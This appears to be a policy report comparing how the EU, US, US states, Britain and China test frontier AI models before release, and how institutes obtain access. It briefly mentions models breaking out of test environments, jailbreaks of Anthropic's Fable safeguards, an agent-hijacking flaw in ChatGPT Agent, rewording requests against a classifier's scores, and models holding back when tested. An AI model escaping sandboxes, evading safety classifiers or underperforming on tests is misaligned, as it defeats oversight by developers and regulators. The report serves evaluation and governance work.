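The developer must evaluate its own model, including through organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse it, and then assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The risks include the four that the AI Office's testing unit covers and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

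The act doesn't specify what makes an evaluation good. Much of that detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter calls for developers to use independent outside evaluators as well as run their own tests, with exceptions such as when a model is no riskier than one already assessed. Signing the code is the easiest way to show compliance with the act, but companies that refuse to sign must still comply.

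The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, were not on the list. Many of the signatories probably build nothing near the threshold, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many frontier models the code covers. The absence of the three Chinese companies matters more, because they publish some of the most capable open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run).

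#### What the AI Office can do

The EU AI Office checks compliance, with advice from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

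The scheme does not require developers to get approval before a launch. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the office's "first tool of choice" and says formal powers are for cases where talks are not enough.

The Commission first used those powers in late August, after a summer in which models from several companies had broken out of their test environments. Accounts differ on the date and the number of companies. The legal publisher Mondaq dates the first requests for information to 29 August and says the copyright questions alone went to more than 30 companies. However, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that requests had already gone to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. In October, Henna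 Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data. Her figures add up to roughly the total that Borak reported, so they are probably right.

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) says the safety questions cover protection against theft by people or other AI systems, the access companies give outside evaluators, what companies do with those evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen added that the Commission had sent guidance on how to run an external evaluation. Ignoring a request, or answering it misleadingly, can bring the same maximum fine as breaking the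 underlying rules.

Requests like these can lead to a formal investigation, but they are not a finding that anyone broke the law, and in October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. The Commission may also find the next step hard, because its right to evaluate a model is of limited use without somewhere secure to do it. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was still building its own test environments. There is better evidence that it is willing to punish large American companies, since it fined Google €890 million in July under a different digital law.

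### The American federal government

Congress has not passed a law on testing frontier models. The main federal instrument is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Its testing scheme depends entirely on a model's hacking ability. Officials develop a classified benchmark for that ability and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting others, decides which models reach the threshold and so count as covered frontier models. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

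Taking part is voluntary at every stage. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to these partners, which could be weeks before public release. Several summaries, including HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), instead describe the 30 days as coming before public release. According to Mondaq, the White House had originally proposed 90 days and postponed a signing ceremony in May over fears for American competitiveness. The final text rules out using its testing section to create mandatory licensing.

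Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a published list of the most worrying hacking skills would interest criminals. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director has authority over both the standard and who meets it, with no outside check for errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on the developers' money, act as independent assessors while government agencies keep the final decision. This would help catch mistakes but lengthen a review that companies already wanted shorter. It would help other governments less, because they still would not know what the threshold was.

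#### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary scheme. They finished it in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders know about it mostly from unnamed people who attended or heard about White House briefings.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models. During the review, models stay in high-security environments with limited staff access and detailed logs of who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the finished product. A test of an earlier version may miss what later training adds. It was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

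If these reports are right, the framework is narrower than the order, which does not limit covered frontier models to closed ones. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials had told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. An extension would cover American open models fairly easily but would be much less useful against Chinese ones, because the scheme depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with Washington. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), referring to models from Moonshot and Alibaba.

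#### Export controls as a sanction

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power when it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The reported trigger was a way around Fable's safeguards that gave access to its full hacking ability. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. It could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department let some vetted users back onto Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

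The legal basis for the export controls was unusual. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had long advised companies that remote use of software over the internet is not an export, and that a bill pending in Congress would give the department the authority it had just used. A customer with staff in Canada sued. At a congressional hearing in July, the department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, said officials had based the decision on the government's own risk assessment, and he named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also told lawmakers that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary route.

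Given that remark, "voluntary" is an inadequate description of the American system. Anthropic received the letter even though it had given the government a preview of the model and worked with it on the risks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that at the end of June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. A developer in this position has good reason to agree to tests that no law requires, but it knows much less than it would in Europe about which results would prompt the government to intervene or what it could do to fix the problem.

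#### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. A company first monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. An internal team makes sure the monitoring works, an independent external auditor assesses it, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

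Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord has no penalties. *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (NDTV Profit, 2026) adds that the text does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, the two things that most affect how hard an audit is to pass.

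The accord has since gained a timetable. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January. These deadlines are short, and the companies have not yet said what the auditors will measure. Still, the accord covers biological and chemical risks, which the June order leaves out, and publicly missing a deadline may embarrass a company.

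### The American states

California has gone further than Congress. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments and any part outside evaluators played in them.

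California does not run or prescribe tests. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as a company breaking its own framework, but the act gives nobody the power to withdraw a model. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue, compared with 3% in Europe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's, with the same 10^26 threshold. A dedicated New York office will oversee developers, who can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

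#### The federal attempt to override state law

The White House and much of the technology industry want a single national rule in place of these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The White House proposed a national standard in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues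 that neither the president nor the commission can erase a state law on its own.

Political pressure has worked better than legal argument against state AI rules. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's author and the administration were both Republican.

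The FRONTIER Act, a House bill with the same 10^26 threshold, would originally have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed that it override only weaker state laws. Democrats have won majorities in both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the change. SB 53 looks safe for now, since a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

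### Britain

Britain has no statute on frontier models, so there is no threshold of computing power or capability above which a developer must have a model tested. UK AISI tests models by agreement with developers. If it finds a serious problem, it can tell the developer, advise ministers or publish its findings, but it cannot order a change or delay a launch.

The Labour Party promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, but this has not become law. A private member's bill that Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced in the House of Lords in March 2025 would have created an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators. Such bills seldom pass without government support.

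The lack of a law has hindered UK AISI less than one might expect, as its access to Mythos showed. So far, goodwill and skilled staff have helped it more than legal powers have helped the EU. But the EU has had those powers for only four months, and they would still bind a developer that stopped cooperating.

### China

The main Chinese rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. A service must be tested if it can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots of any size. The measures do not cover a laboratory that builds a very capable model but does not offer it to the Chinese public.

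Before launch, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A 2024 technical document, TC260-003, sets out the assessment in more detail than any Western rule. The provider writes at least 2,000 questions and draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and the model must answer at least 90% of those acceptably. The provider also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The refusal rate must be at least 95% for the first set and no more than 5% for the second. A similar national standard followed in November 2025.

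Other regimes could usefully borrow the last requirement, because without it a model that refuses everything would pass. The questions cover politics, discrimination, commercial secrets and privacy, and have little to do with how well a model hacks or designs pathogens. A government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, does discuss loss of control and help with weapons, but it is not binding.

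China's regulator can delay a launch, order corrections or have a service suspended. China is the only one of these governments that regularly makes a provider wait for an official answer before a public release. Its procedures are the strictest of the group, but they provide very little information about the dangers that most worry UK AISI.

### Two models of equal ability

Suppose an American company and a Chinese company each release a model this winter, and the two models are equally capable, including at hacking. The American model is closed and took 5×10^25 operations to train. The Chinese model is open-weight, and its developer has not disclosed how much computing power it used for training. Both models are available in Europe.

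| Regime | Closed American model | Open-weight Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Presumed to have systemic risk; developer must evaluate it; AI Office has its full powers | The same if training took more than 10^25 operations; otherwise only if the Commission designates it |
| US federal | Voluntary hacking test and review of up to 30 days; accord applies if the developer signed; export controls possible | Outside the reported framework and the accord; CAISI can test the public copy |
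| California and New York | No duties for this model, because it is below 10^26 | None at that level of computing power or less |
| Britain | UK AISI can test it if the developer agrees | UK AISI can test the public copy |
| China | No filing unless the company offers it to the Chinese public | Assessment and filing for a public chatbot; release of the weights alone is harder to fit under the measures |

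Only the EU might put both models under the same duties. Even there, much depends on how much compute the Chinese developer used in training, which the Commission may not know. If the company used as little as DeepSeek did for V3, the presumption would not apply, and the Commission would have to show from the model's abilities that it belonged in the category. The Commission can demand the information, and it sent requests to Chinese companies in August, but a company with no European staff or revenue might ignore them.

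Even if both models were equally dangerous, the open-weight one would be harder to control after release. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can repair a safeguard overnight or switch the model off, as Anthropic did in June. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it. An order to withdraw it would take it off the main websites and discourage European businesses from using it, but a criminal gang would keep its copy. American export controls would not help, because they restrict what leaves the United States, and this model would be coming in. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, but the American framework, as reported, does not cover the open-weight one.

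That omission has some justification. The US government can't make Moonshot hand over an unreleased model, and a rule that bound only American open models might push users towards Chinese ones. An understanding with China on pre-release tests could deal with that problem, which American law can't solve alone. The thresholds would be easier to fix. The EU and California both base theirs on computing power, but California's is ten times higher, so the American model in this example is regulated as a risk in the EU and treated as an ordinary product in California. The two could align their thresholds without settling any deeper disagreement about how to regulate AI.

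### Disagreement inside one jurisdiction

Much of the inconsistency is within the United States, where a developer could face four definitions of which models are covered. The June order covers models that exceed a secret threshold for hacking ability, and the August framework reportedly adds that they must be closed. The accord applies to "frontier models" in general, while California's act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations by certain developers. The federal government has also contradicted itself on licensing. The June order disclaimed mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department demanded a licence from Anthropic.

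Rules also vary by state. The technology trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA opposes state regulation and has a reason to make the number sound alarming, and most of those laws presumably have nothing to do with frontier models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are quite similar, so state laws on frontier safety are less fragmented than the total suggests.

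Europe has a milder version of the same problem. The AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the products that other companies build on them. Different officials can therefore be responsible for a dangerous model and a dangerous product based on it, and some national authorities may lack staff. The EU has also moved to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over models.

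Mutual recognition of test results would change little about which models the rules cover or what regulators can do. It would not settle when the Commerce Department should use export controls, or whether California or the federal government regulates a company in San Francisco. Congress could in principle use a treaty to override state laws, but it has already rejected simpler ways to do so.

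## How testers get access to a model before release

No law in Britain or the United States obliges developers to hand over unreleased models, so testing there starts with an agreement, and the developer can decide how much to share for each model.

### The agreements

In August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. It would receive major new models before and after release, and it planned to work closely with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Such memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so a company could withhold its next model without breaking the law.

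CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had also updated its memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a spokesperson in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The purpose of the agreements had shifted since the 2024 announcement, which is mostly about safety research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* puts national security first and describes the tests as a way to help the government learn where it stands in international AI competition. The NIST announcement doesn't mention Britain, but that may mean little, because CAISI and UK AISI had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems together the year before.

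Less is publicly known about UK AISI's agreements, which are also voluntary. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI would give models to both institutes, but it describes British terms only for Microsoft. Those terms cover dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI the same early access as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders mostly learn about access when a company or the institute discloses it.

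### What each form of access reveals

Once a developer has decided to share a model, it has to choose what the testers will work with.

| Form of access | What the tester gets | What it helps to find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | The product as customers will use it | Whether safeguards hold against a determined user | Abilities hidden behind refusals |
| Reduced safeguards | A version that rarely or never refuses | The full extent of dangerous knowledge and skill | How hard it is for a real user to reach that ability |
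| Signals from the safeguards | Scores and reasoning from the systems that watch the model | Which layer stopped an attack, and how narrowly | Dangers that no safeguard looks for |
| Internals | The model's parameters and the numbers it computes as it works | Signs that the model recognises a test or holds back; how easily retraining removes its refusals | A good deal, because methods for reading internals are immature |

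The third row concerns classifiers, smaller AI systems that many companies run alongside the main model to flag harmful requests. Suppose a classifier blocks any request that scores above 0.5. A tester with the ordinary interface sees only that two versions of a request were both blocked, while a tester who can see the scores might learn that rewording the request lowered its score from 0.9 to 0.6, and could try more changes of the same kind. A criminal wouldn't see the scores, so a weakness found this way may be harder to exploit than it looks. But criminals have more time than testers, and giving testers the scores partly makes up for the difference.

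OpenAI gave UK AISI two of these forms for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the British testers had versions without the usual refusals and could read the reasoning of the model that monitored safety. This access let them find the dozen or more weaknesses that OpenAI then fixed. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session and impersonate the user. The attack combined ordinary software bugs with a trick that hijacked the agent, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A tester given only the model, even with few safeguards, would probably have missed these flaws because they depended on the software around it.

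Neither of NIST's announcements mentions access to a model's internals. Developers have strong reasons to refuse it, since anyone who copies the parameters has the whole model.

The version of the model that testers receive matters as much as the form of access. In April 2026 UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network. The exercise has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours, the AI Security Institute estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and failed to complete a second exercise involving industrial equipment. A month later the institute tested a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development, which finished the first exercise in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly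 in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, luck could explain part of the improvement. Still, a tester who receives an early checkpoint may end up describing a weaker model than the one the public gets. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a better arrangement, in which US CAISI and UK AISI had access at several stages of development.

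### Time, security and the power to say no

Testers also need time and computing power. In the network exercise, UK AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each of ten attempts, and the model was still improving when it reached the limit. A tester with a smaller allowance would have reported that the model was less dangerous. Anthropic says that outside testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of its Fable 5 model in the weeks before launch. That total covers the US government, UK AISI, several private groups and Anthropic itself, so the British share could be large or quite small.

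An unreleased model with its safeguards removed would be valuable to thieves, so developers want to know how testers will protect it. CAISI can test in classified environments. When Politico asked the European Commission in May about its precautions, the Commission said only that it would take the necessary ones. But the developers' own security may be weaker than the testers'. Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AISI's chief scientist, said in October that the companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

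After testing, the developer decides what to do about the results. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June 2026, a peer said UK AISI had found ways around Fable's safeguards, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have a legal power to delay launches. The minister confirmed that UK AISI had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before release but did not take up the proposal, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Both accounts can be true, because a narrow jailbreak might still yield instructions for one dangerous substance.

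The developer's home government can also say no. Until June 2026 this was mostly a theoretical point.

### Spring 2026, when London had Mythos and Brussels did not

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and limited it to selected companies in a cyber-defence programme called Project Glasswing. UK AISI also had access. By May, the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic but still did not have access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier avoided a Bloomberg journalist's question about whether the Commission had requested the model.

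OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being pressed. Regnier confirmed and welcomed the offer, but the Commission had not decided whether the model would go to the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA or the Commission's own technology department. The AI Office's enforcement powers had not yet begun, so the Commission, like the UK, could only ask for access. The UK, however, had a team that companies already knew and a record of finding faults they wanted to fix.

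### June, when Washington cut off foreign users

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department issued its export-control order, which led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Taken literally, it also shut out the British testers who had worked on the models a few weeks earlier.

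Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

It is harder to judge whether the order was justified. Anthropic says the letter gave no details and that officials offered only verbal evidence. The company traced the concern to a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says every other model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the bypass did not unlock Fable's full hacking ability,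 although other accounts had suggested it did. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. The company also reports that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after a fix and found both versions extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency order three days after launch.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, with conditions. Sobhan reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to cooperate on protocols for these two models and future ones, and that he could reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic promised designated US government partners, and no other government, earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. Some European lawmakers complained that the United States had a "kill switch".

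Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, which describes the request as the first of its kind. OpenAI confirmed the request on 26 June, according to Reuters. In July, CNBC's sources said the government would now have to approve the companies' lists of early partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that a White House official denied that the White House approved releases and called participation voluntary.

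### September, when UK AISI lost Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving UK AISI access. The Financial Times first reported this, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Unnamed British officials feared that American companies more widely would become protectionist. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was available only to a group of other American organisations.

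UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had been excluded from pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. He added that nobody outside the United States had the model, and that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, ENISA began testing Mythos 5 at about this time, after months of talks, but not 5.1.

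On 24 September Politico reported a broader restriction, saying that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The White House did not comment, and neither company confirmed the request (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

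A senior American official, speaking anonymously, gave Politico the reason: "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Washington wanted to review the models and make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Press reports differ on what "US systems" means. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says officials would "take steps" to secure them, which suggests repairing American computer networks before anyone else received a powerful hacking model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says the government would secure the models themselves. Repairs to the most important networks could justify a short head start, but a review of the models could last as long as officials liked.

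The claim about "every" model is also hard to reconcile with UK AISI's testing of Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their general release. American testers may have finished with each of those models first, in which case the policy was to take turns and Britain lost its turn only with Mythos 5.1. Or the policy may have been newer than the official made it sound.

In a conciliatory statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, UK AISI said it continued to work closely with the US government and both companies, and that no country could tackle these risks alone. It didn't say whether it had lost access. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had spent that week at the United Nations proposing a single set of global standards for AI, with UK AISI in a leading role. Trump called the idea of worldwide regulation a "globalist scheme".

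### October, when access returned

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision and that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the change. Butcher, citing the Telegraph, credits private lobbying by Narayan and says the change covered Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, the only two developers named in the September reports.

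Butcher also writes that a White House order led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. This is plausible because Anthropic said at the launch that it was working with the US government to widen access. But the other reports describe a request rather than an order, and do not establish that it came before 1 September. Anthropic may have been following instructions or acting cautiously after losing its main products for nearly three weeks in June.

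On 12 October, Narayan gave the firmest British confirmation of access, saying that scientists at UK AISI were evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express noted that he did not name all the models and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. It is unclear from his statement whether UK AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Narayan was careful about how long the arrangement would last, saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

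### Would a common regime have secured access?

Access depends a lot on the developer's nationality. In June the US government stopped foreigners from using an American model, and in September it asked two American companies to make British testers wait. Britain could do nothing comparable. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected more such restrictions. He argued that the US government now treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a foreign institute that depends on early access can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called a British strategy that relied on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

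But nationality can't explain why the UK had access to Mythos Preview when the EU didn't, because both are foreign to Anthropic. It also can't explain OpenAI's offer to the European Commission. When the US government doesn't object, the companies choose their testers, and they seem to prefer competent ones they already trust. Google DeepMind's headquarters are in London, which may help explain why the one model Narayan could name was Google's.

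Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded to the loss of Mythos 5.1 by calling for mandatory testing. A British law would help against a company that didn't want to cooperate, but it would be much weaker against an American export ban. A company subject to both would almost certainly obey the ban, and might keep the model out of Britain altogether. A testing treaty among countries that do not build frontier models would face the same problem, although leaving both the EU and Britain would cost a company more than leaving Britain alone.

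A treaty that included the United States could let American officials test a model first and then require the developer to give it to partner institutes within, say, two weeks. This would address the US government's stated worry about its own systems and keep partner institutes from being permanently excluded. But the US and UK already had an agreement to cooperate on testing, and it didn't prevent the September request. A stronger agreement would need to limit what the White House could do in the name of national security. Trump was openly hostile to much weaker ideas that same week, so a common regime acceptable to him would probably not have preserved UK AISI's access.

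No American objection was publicly known in the spring, but the European Commission still hadn't settled who would receive a model or how they would protect it. An agreed procedure might have helped by settling both questions before Mythos existed.

McBride's forecast also looks too bleak after October. The reported reversal came 17 days after Politico's story, through lobbying rather than a treaty. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had said that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If so, the United States loses useful testing when it shuts the British out, which gives Britain some bargaining power as long as its institute remains better than the American one. This bargaining power is less secure than a legal right, though it has worked faster so far.

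### Open-weight models

If anyone can download a model, an institute can test it without an agreement with the developer or the approval of a foreign government. It can test the model for as long as it likes, retrain it to remove its refusals, and study its internals, which is the form of access that closed developers guard most carefully. The institute still needs enough computing power to run the model, which may be an obstacle for a small institute.

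Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, and on at least one independent benchmark it matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6, according to The Next Web. The joint British and American assessment also came out in July, too late for the kind of repairs that OpenAI made to GPT-5 before its release.

Open models also make restrictions on closed ones less effective. Anthropic lists Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model, among the models that could write the exploit demonstration behind the June order. If that test was sound, the order blocked foreigners' access to an ability they could get from a Chinese competitor.

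## Why two testers can reach different results on the same model

Institutes with full access to the same model can still get different results from it. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same school maths problems to Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The model got 96.4% of them right in the American test and 89.9% in Singapore's. When the teams compared code and logs, they found that they had set different limits on how much the model could write and used different rules for picking the final answer out of its working. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

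This was the pilot for a series of joint tests by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of ten institutes, and the figures come from the Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The participants wanted to compare methods, and they knew the problems were too easy to reveal much about Llama. The Network has since run two larger exercises for the same purpose, and Singapore and South Korea have run another test together. These four tests are the best public evidence on why testers disagree.

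### The steps of a capability test

Hacking tests are the easiest to analyze, because whether the model succeeded is usually a matter of fact. In a capture-the-flag task, the tester hides a short string of text (the flag) in a computer system or behind a puzzle, and the model succeeds if it finds the string. Members of the Network ran two sets of these tasks in their third joint exercise. They published the first results in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave a full account the following January. The teams tested two open models, which they call Model E and Model F, and normally allowed ten attempts at each task.

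The tester's first choice, which tasks to use, affected the results in this exercise more than any other. Intercode has 79 fairly easy tasks, and Cybench has 40 at a professional level. Model E found the flag in about two thirds of its attempts on Intercode and about a tenth on Cybench. Both sets measure "hacking ability", so two testers who each used a different set would reach very different conclusions about the same model.

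Tasks can also be too easy. In May 2026 UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its standard hacking set, which would take a person up to 12 hours. The institute could tell that the models were very good, but not how much harder a task would have to be before they started to fail.

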